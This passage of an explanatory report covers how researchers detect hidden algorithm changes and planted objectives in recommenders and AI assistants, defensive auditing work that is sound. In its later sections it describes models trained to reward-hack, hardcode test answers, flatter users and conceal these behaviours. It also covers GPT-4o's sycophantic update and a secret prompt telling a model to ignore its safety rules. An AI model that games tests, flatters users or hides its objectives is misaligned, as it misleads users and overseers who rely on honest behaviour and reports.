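Amazon might avoid recommending anything that could sell out within hours, and this explanation is harder to rule out. When the biggest seller runs out, the others may have only a few units left. Chen and Tsai reply that the boxes didn't change when an outside seller came or went. However, losing one small seller threatens a product's availability much less than losing Amazon does, so this check is weaker than the others.

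The study measures recommendations, whereas steering is an effect on choices. Chen and Tsai also estimated how much more closely sales of two products moved together when a box linked them. The increase was at least 50% larger when the box pointed to a product that only third parties sold, which suggests that Amazon was passing over better matches. But this estimate compares different products, so the evidence is weaker than for the 8-point effect. *What's in the Box?* comes closer to measuring choices. It compares Amazon's American site, which often suggests alternatives to its own Amazon Basics range, with its Canadian site, which systematically withholds them. Rival products that were suggested in the US but not in Canada lost 11% of their sales volume.

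The stockouts Chen and Tsai studied provide a baseline that is hard to find on a commercial site: the same recommendation when the company has less to gain from it. Their result is good evidence that Amazon's recommendations serve the company beyond neutral help. But it is not evidence that Amazon changed its objective, which may have been the same throughout those months and for years before.

### Dating a change

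To find out whether an objective changed, researchers need measurements over time. They search these for a structural break, a date when the data's statistical behaviour changes abruptly. One common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The table shows CUSUM applied to an invented account's average views per post each week, in millions.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
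| Views | 10 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 22 | 18 | 20 |
| Difference from the average of 15 | −5 | −3 | −7 | −5 | +5 | +7 | +3 | +5 |
| Running total | −5 | −8 | −15 | −20 | −15 | −8 | −5 | 0 |

The researcher calculates the average weekly views over the whole period, subtracts it from each week's views and keeps a running total of the differences. The total falls while views are below average and rises once they are above it. The total is furthest from zero after week 4, so that is the most likely date of the break.

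Any series has some week in which its running total is furthest from zero, so the researcher also has to check how often chance would produce such a large swing. One way to do this is to shuffle the weeks. In this example, the total can reach 20 in either direction only if the four low weeks or the four high weeks all come first. That happens in 2 of the 70 possible arrangements of low and high weeks, or about 3% of the time.

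Shuffling assumes that each week's figure is independent of the next, which is rarely true online. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) found that 98.5% of any departure from the normal level of reactions to Facebook posts carried over to the following week. At that rate, a departure takes about 46 weeks to halve. Such a series drifts up and down for months at a time, and a test that ignores the carry-over will detect breaks that have no particular cause.

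Even a proper test can establish only when a break in the data occurred, not whether the operator changed the algorithm, users changed their behaviour or something happened in the world.

### Musk's posts after 13 July 2024

On 13 July 2024, less than an hour after a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump, Elon Musk endorsed Trump on X, which Musk owns (FitzGerald). Two Australian researchers, Graham and Andrejevic, examined how posts on X had performed between January and 25 October of that year. In *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, Iyer (2024) reports that they ran a CUSUM test on Musk's figures and found a break that coincided with the endorsement.

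They then compared Musk's account with those of other prominent political figures, including Tucker Carlson, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris. Engagement with those accounts had also risen, so dividing Musk's growth by theirs shows how much more his rose. For views, this gives 2.38 / 1.57 = 1.52, an uplift of 52%.

| | Musk's increase | Increase for comparison accounts | Musk's relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
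| Views | 138% | 57% | 52% |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% | 34% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 24% |

Graham and Andrejevic write that Musk's boost was particularly large in retweets and likes, but relative to the other accounts, it was largest in views. Retweets per view rose by about 42% for Musk and 61% for the others. His smaller increase could mean that X had started showing his posts to people who cared less about them, or that curious people had come to look at the most talked-about account on the site without liking what they read.

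Iyer also reports the comparison as a difference, with Musk's posts gaining about 6.4 million more views each than the other accounts' posts. This makes the effect look larger than the ratio does, because Musk started 4.43 million views ahead. If every account had grown by the same 57%, his lead would also have grown by 57%, or about 2.5 million views, without any special treatment.

### Why the date can't settle the cause

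Using comparison accounts removes the effect of anything that influenced all accounts equally, such as extra visitors to X during a dramatic campaign. But there is no reason to expect that the events of 13 July did so. Musk owned the site and had just endorsed a candidate who had survived a shooting, so many people would have looked at his posts that week under any algorithm. He later spent more than $100 million on the campaign, which kept him in the news until the end of the data. However, Harris became a presidential candidate that month, which probably raised the comparison figures and made Musk's uplift look smaller.

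The algorithm may well have amplified Musk's posts without any change in its objective. A feed that ranks posts by expected engagement shows an account's posts more often when people start to engage with them more. A surge of interest on 13 July would have led X to recommend his posts more widely. Outsiders would see the same rise in views if an engineer had manually boosted his account.

Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that nobody can know for sure without access to the company's systems. They consider a deliberate boost plausible partly because Musk had reportedly had about 80 engineers increase the reach of his posts in 2023. X had also restricted researchers' access to data, so they couldn't be certain they had every post.

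A blog post with the same title as the report it criticizes, *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, points out that the report never mentions the assassination attempt and has not been peer reviewed. It also objects that the second part of the analysis compared five Republican-leaning accounts, belonging to commentators and Donald Trump Jr., with five Democratic-leaning accounts that all belonged to politicians or party leaders. That part of the analysis dated the break to 14 July for all types of engagement. The Republican-leaning accounts gained about 950,000 extra views, but retweets did not differ significantly between the parties.

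A more informative comparison would use accounts that the day's events affected about as much as Musk's but that X had no reason to promote. Such accounts may not exist, in which case researchers could check whether interest in Musk rose by a similar amount elsewhere, such as in web searches or on other social networks. If it rose by half everywhere, the day's events alone could explain his 52% increase in views.

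### Facebook's retreat from news

Talaga and colleagues had a better opportunity to test the method because Meta, which owns Facebook, had announced that it would show people less news. They collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025, and about 400,000 posts by 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. Facebook doesn't publish view counts, so they counted reactions instead.

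Their test found 11 breaks. For each one, they compared how reactions to news changed with how reactions to the other pages changed:

τ = (news after / news before) / (other pages after / other pages before)

A τ of 1 means that reactions to news changed in the same proportion as reactions to the other pages. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news posts fell by about 78% while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. That gives a τ of 0.22 / 1.78 = 0.12, so reactions to news fell 88% relative to the other pages.

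Two drops were large enough to distinguish from chance. Average reactions per news post fell from 1,793 to 1,185 in spring 2022 and from 845 to 520 in summer 2023. The researchers link both drops to steps Meta took against news. After Meta ended the policy in January 2025, the average rose from 633 to 1,193.

They also checked other explanations. News organisations had not posted less, Facebook had not lost American users, and news sharing had not fallen on other platforms. Visits to a sample of the news organisations' own websites had stayed fairly steady. Tiredness with news would not easily explain why people's interest returned around the time the policy ended.

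The dates fit less well than the overall pattern. The test places the 2022 drop between 14 March and 22 May, but Meta began extending the policy to more users on 24 May and applied it worldwide only in July. The policy could have had an earlier effect, since Meta had been testing it for over a year. However, Talaga and colleagues found 399 policy announcements over the nine years, about one every eight days, so almost any break would fall close to one. They reduced this problem by narrowing the list to the most important announcements, but they chose those knowing what they wanted to explain.

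One break, around the end of October 2022, matched none of the main events. Reactions to news were 29% lower in the months after it than in the months before. The US midterm elections took place around that time, but elections tend to raise reactions to news in these data. Meta may have made a change that it didn't announce, or an earlier step may have taken effect gradually.

### Sixty-three changes during an experiment

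Outsiders would expect fewer problems of this kind when a platform cooperates with researchers and allows random assignment. Facebook did both for the 2020 chronological feed experiment mentioned earlier (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). From 24 September to 23 December, one group had a chronological feed while a control group kept the ordinary algorithmic feed. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, and many readers concluded that Facebook's algorithm protected people from misinformation.

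But the algorithmic feed changed partway through the study. Around the election on 3 November, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break glass" measures to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues' paper didn't report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) examines how these measures might have affected the result.

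They used a separate Meta dataset that records how often people viewed links on Facebook. They classified more than a thousand news sources using Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates outlets for accuracy, and calculated the share of all news views that went to untrustworthy sources. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, that share was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Ratings from another organisation, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

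With the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed set at 100, the share in the algorithmic feed is 59.1, an advantage of 40.9%. The emergency changes covered 51 of the 91 days. If they lowered the algorithmic figure by 24% on those days, the average reduction was roughly 13%, so without the changes the figure would have been about 68 and the advantage about 32%. If the 24% reduction had applied for the whole experiment, the figure without the changes would have been 59.1 / 0.76 = 77.8 and the advantage about 22%.

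On these figures, the ordinary algorithm still showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the experiment overstated the difference by between a quarter and nearly double. This range is only indicative because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted any post by a user with at least two reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to poorly rated outlets. The 24% drop also has no comparison group, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of false claims about the election could have hidden an even larger effect. They write that the emergency changes "may" explain a considerable portion of the reported difference. The abstract of the version in *Science* states more firmly that the measures reduced misinformation in the control group.

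Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. This is a reasonable answer about generality, because no experiment on one version of a feed can show what every other version would do, but it addresses validity less completely. People were assigned to feeds at random, so the difference between the groups is a real effect of the feeds they had during those three months. However, the control condition was a mixture of two algorithms, and readers who thought they were learning about Facebook's normal feed could not have known this. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a critique of research that relies on platforms' cooperation, adds that none of the collaboration's original publications explicitly mentioned the changes.

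Platforms don't register changes to their algorithms the way researchers can register an experiment's design in advance. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could improve its feed until the study ends. They don't claim that Meta did so in 2020, and the election was reason enough for the emergency measures.

### What a break needs before it counts as an objective shift

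Investigators should first check whether a break also appears in similar accounts, products or pages that the suspected change would not have affected. Talaga and colleagues had 21 such pages. Without them, they could not have told whether reactions had fallen only for news or for everything. The comparison works only if nothing else affected the two groups differently at the time. On Facebook, the researchers could check the main alternative explanations against outside data. On X, another possible cause arose on the same day as the break, and more data on views and likes from those accounts could not rule it out.

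Researchers also need evidence from inside the company, because an unchanged objective can produce a new pattern when users or the news change. Meta's announcements provided this evidence for the decline of news on Facebook, though they also mean that the shift wasn't undisclosed. The count of 63 emergency changes in 2020 comes from a congressional investigation into the attack on the US Capitol. Bagchi and colleagues' viewing data could show that something happened in early November, but not that Meta had changed the algorithm 63 times. The public still doesn't know the timing and effect of most of those changes. Legal orders to preserve internal records matter because the records can disappear before anyone asks for them.

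The source code that X published in 2023 can't replace such evidence. The public copy had not changed since July 2023, but as Bekavac and Mayer explain, outsiders can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

They traced X's larger 2025 release backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out. Most of the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. For example, the code multiplies the score of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by 0.75, but X can override that number in the running system. An engineer could change it to 0.5 or 1 and alter what millions of people see without changing the published code.

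## Repeated tests of assistants for silent changes and hidden objectives

An auditor can check whether an AI assistant has changed by sending it the same prompts in spring and autumn and comparing the answers. Because the auditor writes the prompts, a surge of public interest can't distort the comparison as it may have with Musk's posts.

The two sets of answers will differ even if nothing has changed, because a language model's output is partly random. The model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt, and sending a prompt ten times produces ten draws from that distribution. The auditor has to work out whether the spring and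 autumn answers could have come from the same distribution.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. It measures how similar the answers are within each set, then subtracts how similar they are across the two sets:

D = E[k(spring, spring′)] + E[k(autumn, autumn′)] − 2 · E[k(spring, autumn)]

Here k is a similarity score for two answers to the same prompt, and E is its average over all such pairs. Gao and colleagues tried several scores and got the best results by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token.

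Suppose an assistant answers a question about headphones with a single brand name, and let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. In spring the assistant names brand A 80% of the time and brand B 20%. In autumn it names each half the time. The probability of a match is 0.68 (0.8² + 0.2²) for two spring answers, 0.50 for two autumn answers, and 0.50 for one answer from each season. D is then 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the assistant hadn't changed, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and D would be zero.

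Even if the model hasn't changed, D is rarely exactly zero in small samples, so the auditor shuffles the data to see how large D could get by chance, as in the earlier example of weekly views. The auditor mixes the answers together, splits them randomly into two groups and recalculates D, repeating this many times. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes at the 5% level that the model has changed.

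A test's power is the chance that it detects a real change. Gao and colleagues measured it by asking models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, ten times each. They compared original models with versions that had been compressed to need less computation or altered to leave a hidden watermark in their text. The median power was 77.4%, though the test detected the mildest compression much less often.

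They also retrained one of Meta's Llama models on 1,000 examples of computer code. After one pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though it used only Wikipedia snippets. This makes the test sensitive, but it also means an alarm doesn't show what the retraining was for.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints run by nine companies. An endpoint is an address where a company serves a particular model to other companies' software. The companies all offered Llama models, whose weights Meta had published, so the researchers could compare each endpoint with the original. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. One Perplexity endpoint differed from the Llama model Perplexity claimed to serve about as much as that model differed from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each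 audit cost less than a dollar. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed, and state that no provider learned of the results before publication.

A model can fail the test for a trivial reason. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ran the same test on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and the model failed every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the failure rate fell to 21%, below the 50% threshold they used for a significant difference.

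### Tracking probabilities every hour

Some endpoints report the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These probabilities contain much more information than a single randomly drawn token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used them to make monitoring cheap enough to run every hour. They sent the letter "x", requested one token in reply and recorded the log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities).

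The log-probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process many users' requests together. The researchers therefore average each token's log-probability over a number of requests and calculate

S = average over tokens of | mean before − mean after |

| | Mean before | Mean after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second token | −1.6 | −1.3 | 0.3 |
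| Third token | −3.0 | −3.2 | 0.2 |

In this invented example, S is 0.2. When the researchers tested the method on small models they had altered, it could detect a single step of retraining. They estimated that hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

They then monitored 189 endpoints of 10 providers hourly for over four months, each time comparing the latest 24 responses with the previous 24. They recorded a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. It probably missed small changes, and might also have missed changes that a provider introduced gradually over several weeks.

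The changes are only "suspected" because the researchers had no independent record of what the providers did. Of the four companies they asked, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. The researchers found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

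The main obstacle is that most endpoints don't return probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers' models, only 23% of 710 working endpoints did. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, so the one-token requests stopped working there.

### Prompts on a knife edge

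In 2026, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues showed in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* how to get similar sensitivity from ordinary text. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to its minimum, so the model should always pick the most likely token. But for some prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations in the calculation determine which one the model picks. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then picks the same token every time.

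To find border inputs, they send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each to record the model's normal behavior, then three times each at every later check. If a prompt is evenly tied between two answers, three samples will agree by chance a quarter of the time, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. But the chance that the samples agree on all five prompts when nothing has changed is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

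In tests on altered models, this method was about as accurate as the best black-box alternative at roughly one-thirtieth of the cost. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One had rare independent confirmation from Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that requests for one Mistral model now went to a different, larger one.

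Zhu and colleagues proposed a different test, which requires the auditor to run a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends an ordinary user's question to the endpoint once and to the copy 100 times, scores all the answers by how expected their words are, and notes where the endpoint's answer ranks. Over many questions, the ranks should be spread evenly if the two models are the same. If the ranks bunch together, the models differ. Because the questions look like normal traffic, a dishonest provider can't easily recognise the audit and send those requests to the genuine model.

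Zhu and colleagues also tried this test on hidden instructions, which makes it particularly relevant to steering. They added a secret prompt instructing the model to ignore its safety rules, and varied the share of requests sent to that version from none to all. Averaged over these shares, the detection rate was 86% to 90%, compared with only 5% to 13% for mild compression. However, an instruction to ignore all safety rules affects many conversations. An auditor who sent general questions could miss a narrower instruction, such as one to favour a brand of headphones, because it might affect only questions about headphones.

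| Method | What the auditor compares | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Full answers to a set of prompts | Earlier answers or a trusted copy |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | An endpoint that reports probabilities |
| Border inputs | First word of the answer to near-tied prompts | Control of the temperature |
| Rank-based test | One answer with 100 from a trusted copy | A copy of the model to run |

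An auditor using a shop's chat window normally can't see probabilities or set the temperature, and the shop is unlikely to hand over a copy of its assistant. The remaining option is to use Model Equality Testing to compare new answers with ones saved in advance. The auditor could instead monitor the underlying model's endpoint, but would miss any instruction the shop adds in its own software.

### When the model changed but its objective didn't

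All four methods can detect changed outputs, but an alarm doesn't mean that the objective has changed.

| What the operator does | Would the tests raise an alarm? | New objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses the model to save money | Often | No |
| Moves it to different hardware | Sometimes | No |
| Instructs it to give shorter answers | Probably | Not a commercial one |
| Instructs it to favour the house brand | If the prompts bring it out | Yes |
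| Retrains it on users' approval | Probably | Possibly |
| Sorts the catalogue by profit before the assistant receives it | Only if the prompts use the catalogue | Yes |

Chauvin and colleagues recount in both papers that xAI's assistant Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt on three occasions in 2025, which were blamed on rogue employees and a faulty update. That same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse, affecting 16% of requests to one model at their peak. The bugs went undetected for weeks. A good monitoring system should have raised an alarm, even though nobody had given Claude a new goal.

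Chauvin and colleagues don't try to separate these causes, because any of them can disrupt a customer's software. They suggest using cheap monitoring to decide when to investigate more closely. An auditor worried about steering would then check whether the assistant's preferences between products have changed.

### A fixed panel of choice questions

A small bias may not show in any single answer. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hidden instruction could make a model's replies more positive or negative overall while each reply still looked normal. To detect commercial bias of this kind, an auditor can send the assistant the same set of questions at regular intervals, such as "Which running shoes should I buy for a first marathon?", and record how often it recommends each brand.

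The wording of the questions has to stay the same across repeated tests. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The models usually answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. When Parikh asked for a recommendation and then which one the model would pick, the most common choice differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories. An auditor who asked a model to name a brand in spring and to recommend one in autumn would therefore record a sharp drop in Nike's share even though the model had not changed.

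The order of the options matters too. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes tests of AI agents that shop on a user's behalf. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market share shifted greatly between products, as the model went from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top row. If a panel always listed the house brand first, this update alone could look like a decision to promote it. Shuffling the products for each query prevents this.

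Ordinary training can also change which brands a model recommends. Parikh examined three models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. One stage, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. It raised the chance of picking the recommended brand over the better-known one by 11 to 24 percentage points, although the data contained almost nothing about brands. In one model's 260,000 pairs, the better answer named the relevant brand only three times. Parikh suspects that the models pick up the preferences of other models that judged the answers, but can't fully explain the effect.

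The auditor therefore needs a comparison, as with breaks in a feed's figures. If a brand's share of recommendations also rises in assistants from companies with no stake in it, the models may simply have a common tendency to recommend it. In Parikh's comparison of AI assistants, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models did so in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did, so a company's models don't always favour its products.

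### How many questions it takes

Suppose an assistant recommends a brand in 20% of its answers in spring, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 26%. The standard formula for the number of queries in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The figure 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. This gives

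n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1924) / 0.0036 ≈ 770

The number depends heavily on the size of the rise.

| Rise in the brand's share | Queries needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | about 80 |
| 20% to 26% | about 770 |
| 20% to 22% | about 6,500 |

Subtracting the change in a rival assistant also adds the random error in measuring that change. If the rival stayed at 20%, the auditor would need about 1,460 queries to each assistant in each period to detect the same 6-point rise.

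The formula also assumes independent queries. Sending one question 770 times doesn't provide them if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about shoppers' questions in general. Suppose an auditor asks 50 questions 16 times each, and the assistant always gives the same answer to a given question. If it recommends the brand for 10 questions in spring and 13 in autumn, the share rises from 20% to 26% over 800 queries. That is strong evidence under the formula, even though only three answers have changed. Answers can easily change on border inputs, where two options are nearly tied, even if the operator has only compressed the model. A panel of several hundred different questions is much safer than a few dozen repeated many times.

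### Personalised answers

An assistant may adapt its answers to a user's location, past conversations or purchases. If an auditor sends all 770 queries from one account, the early ones may influence the later ones. The auditor can avoid this by starting each query in a new session with any memory turned off, but few regular customers use an assistant that way.

Personalisation can also hide strong steering behind a small average change. Suppose an operator promotes a brand to only one customer in ten and raises its share among them from 20% to 80%. The average over all customers rises by 6 points, to 26%, so an auditor who samples customers at random needs the full 770 queries to detect it. An auditor who knew which customers to imitate would need only about ten queries. One who didn't, and wanted to detect a 6-point rise in each of ten customer profiles, would need 7,700 queries per period.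 Even that would miss a group unlike any of the profiles, such as the vulnerable 2% of users whom the assistant in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to recognise.

### Checking every week

Repeated checks create false alarms. If an auditor compares the assistant with the spring baseline every week at the 5% level, and treats the weekly results as independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

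1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

Testing many brands at once causes the same problem. With 42 product categories, the auditor should expect about two false alarms every week.

Dima and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy that divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 52 weekly tests, the significance level for each would be about 0.1%, and the number of queries needed each week would rise from 770 to about 1,680. Comparing each week only with the week before wouldn't help. If a brand gained half a percentage point a week, no single week's change would be noticeable, but its share would rise by 26 points in a year.

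*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that lets an auditor check a model as often as they like. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, prompt by prompt, that the new model behaves differently from the old one. In a simple version, the stake grows by 40% when only the new model recommends the brand, shrinks by 40% when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. The auditor raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20, which nine gains in a row would achieve. If the two models are equally likely to recommend the brand, gains and losses balance out on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many prompts the auditor tests.

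The auditor chooses which behaviour to test, so an alarm from a test of brand recommendations points to a change in those recommendations rather than an irrelevant one such as a missing space. Richter and colleagues also let the auditor set a tolerance to ignore changes too small to matter. They tested the method on toxic language and translation, where it detected changes with hundreds of prompts and kept false alarms below 5%. An outside auditor would have to collect many of the old model's answers in advance, since the operator may withdraw that model without warning.

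Even a perfect panel would show what an assistant favours but not why. An auditor can also look for clues in how the assistant describes each product, as Salvi and colleagues did in the bookshop, but is still inferring a goal from behaviour. To find out how often such inferences are right, researchers choose a goal, give it to a model, and ask others to identify it.

### Searching for a planted goal

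In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether people could discover a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to pursue high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

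Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the game. Results also vary between games. In another game, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

They therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time, and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours. Some resemble commercial steering, such as subtle self-promotion, constant flattery and attempts to make users emotionally attached. The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on sample conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

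The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right, and repeated the run 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| What the agent could use in addition to chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0 |
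| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from an automated auditing program, Petri | 30.9 |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3 |

The three best tools get the model to produce text outside its usual role, where its training to keep quiet may not apply. They worked well only when a second AI model generated a wide variety of prompts. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, its success rate was no higher than with chat alone.

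In a case particularly relevant to personalised steering, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An agent limited to chat rarely discovered this, because it had no reason to claim to work there. But when the models had to write the user's next message, they wrote messages in which the user mentioned working at Anthropic. An agent that saw these messages then tested how the models treated people from different companies. In the versions with the weaker training against confession, it found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

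Some tools for looking inside a model improved the results on easier models, but the best black-box tools did better. Sometimes the agent had the evidence but didn't understand it. One group of models cheated on programming tasks by writing the tests' expected answers into their code. An internal tool pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed the cheating.

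These success rates overstate in some ways what an investigator could achieve. An investigator can't accuse a company on the basis of ten guesses, nine of which may be wrong. Every model also had something to find, so the rates don't measure false accusations. The best tools require access that a shop's chat window doesn't normally provide. An outside auditor's success rate would be closer to the 35.5% in the first row, and even in those tests the agent could write the model's system prompt.

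### Goals that nobody planted

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that learned the behaviour from conversations and received the stronger training, and on those models no tool beat plain chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

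This makes it risky to assume that the tools would find a goal that arose in ordinary training. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour has learned a description that the right prompt may bring out, but nobody writes such documents about a preference that develops by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite research showing that this kind of narrow retraining changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal workings. A goal that emerged gradually from millions of examples might be spread much more widely and be harder to find.

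Nobody appears to have planted the preference for Brooks over Nike. Parikh could question the models freely, compare them at each stage of training and search their training data, and so identified the stage at which the preference grew, but could not establish where it came from. An auditor who found the same preference in a shop's assistant would have far less information, and would also have to consider whether Brooks had paid for it.

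Researchers have tested these tools on goals trained into a model's weights, whereas a shop can put its commercial goal in a written instruction. Outsiders may struggle to infer that goal, but anyone with access to the company's records could read it.

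## Company admissions, investigations and legal powers to inspect

Emails, contracts, reward settings and written instructions can establish what a system's objective was, who chose it and when, while outside tests can only suggest this. Companies seldom publish such records, but some details became public when OpenAI explained a mistake of its own and when US authorities investigated a medical software company and an investment firm.

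### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT try too hard to please its users. The model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy.

OpenAI trains its models using several reward signals with different weights, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

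OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and training can favor either of two replies.

| | Primary score | Thumbs score | Total, weighted 90/10 | Total, weighted 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Praise | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Both weightings use the same two signals, but the first trains the model to criticise the plan and the second trains it to praise the plan. A company could therefore publish a complete list of its signals without revealing a change in how it weights them.

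OpenAI first blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later, the company wrote that, in its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, though none specifically flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its pre-release checks didn't include a test for it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to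 do well.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's written instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This was an undisclosed objective shift as defined earlier, because OpenAI changed what it trained the model to achieve and didn't announce the update, which it had expected to be subtle. But by OpenAI's account, the sycophancy was unintended, and nobody had paid for it. The tests for model changes described earlier could have flagged the update that weekend, and a fixed set of questions could have measured the extra flattery, but neither could have traced it to the thumbs signal.

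The account is still OpenAI's own summary. It doesn't name the people who made the decisions or include the training records, so readers can't check how much each change contributed.

### Practice Fusion's pain alerts

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave tens of thousands of healthcare providers free patient-record software. Part of its income came from drug companies, which paid for alerts that suggested a test or a next step while a doctor was seeing a patient. These alerts were much simpler than a modern recommender, but they could also influence a choice by selecting and arranging the options.

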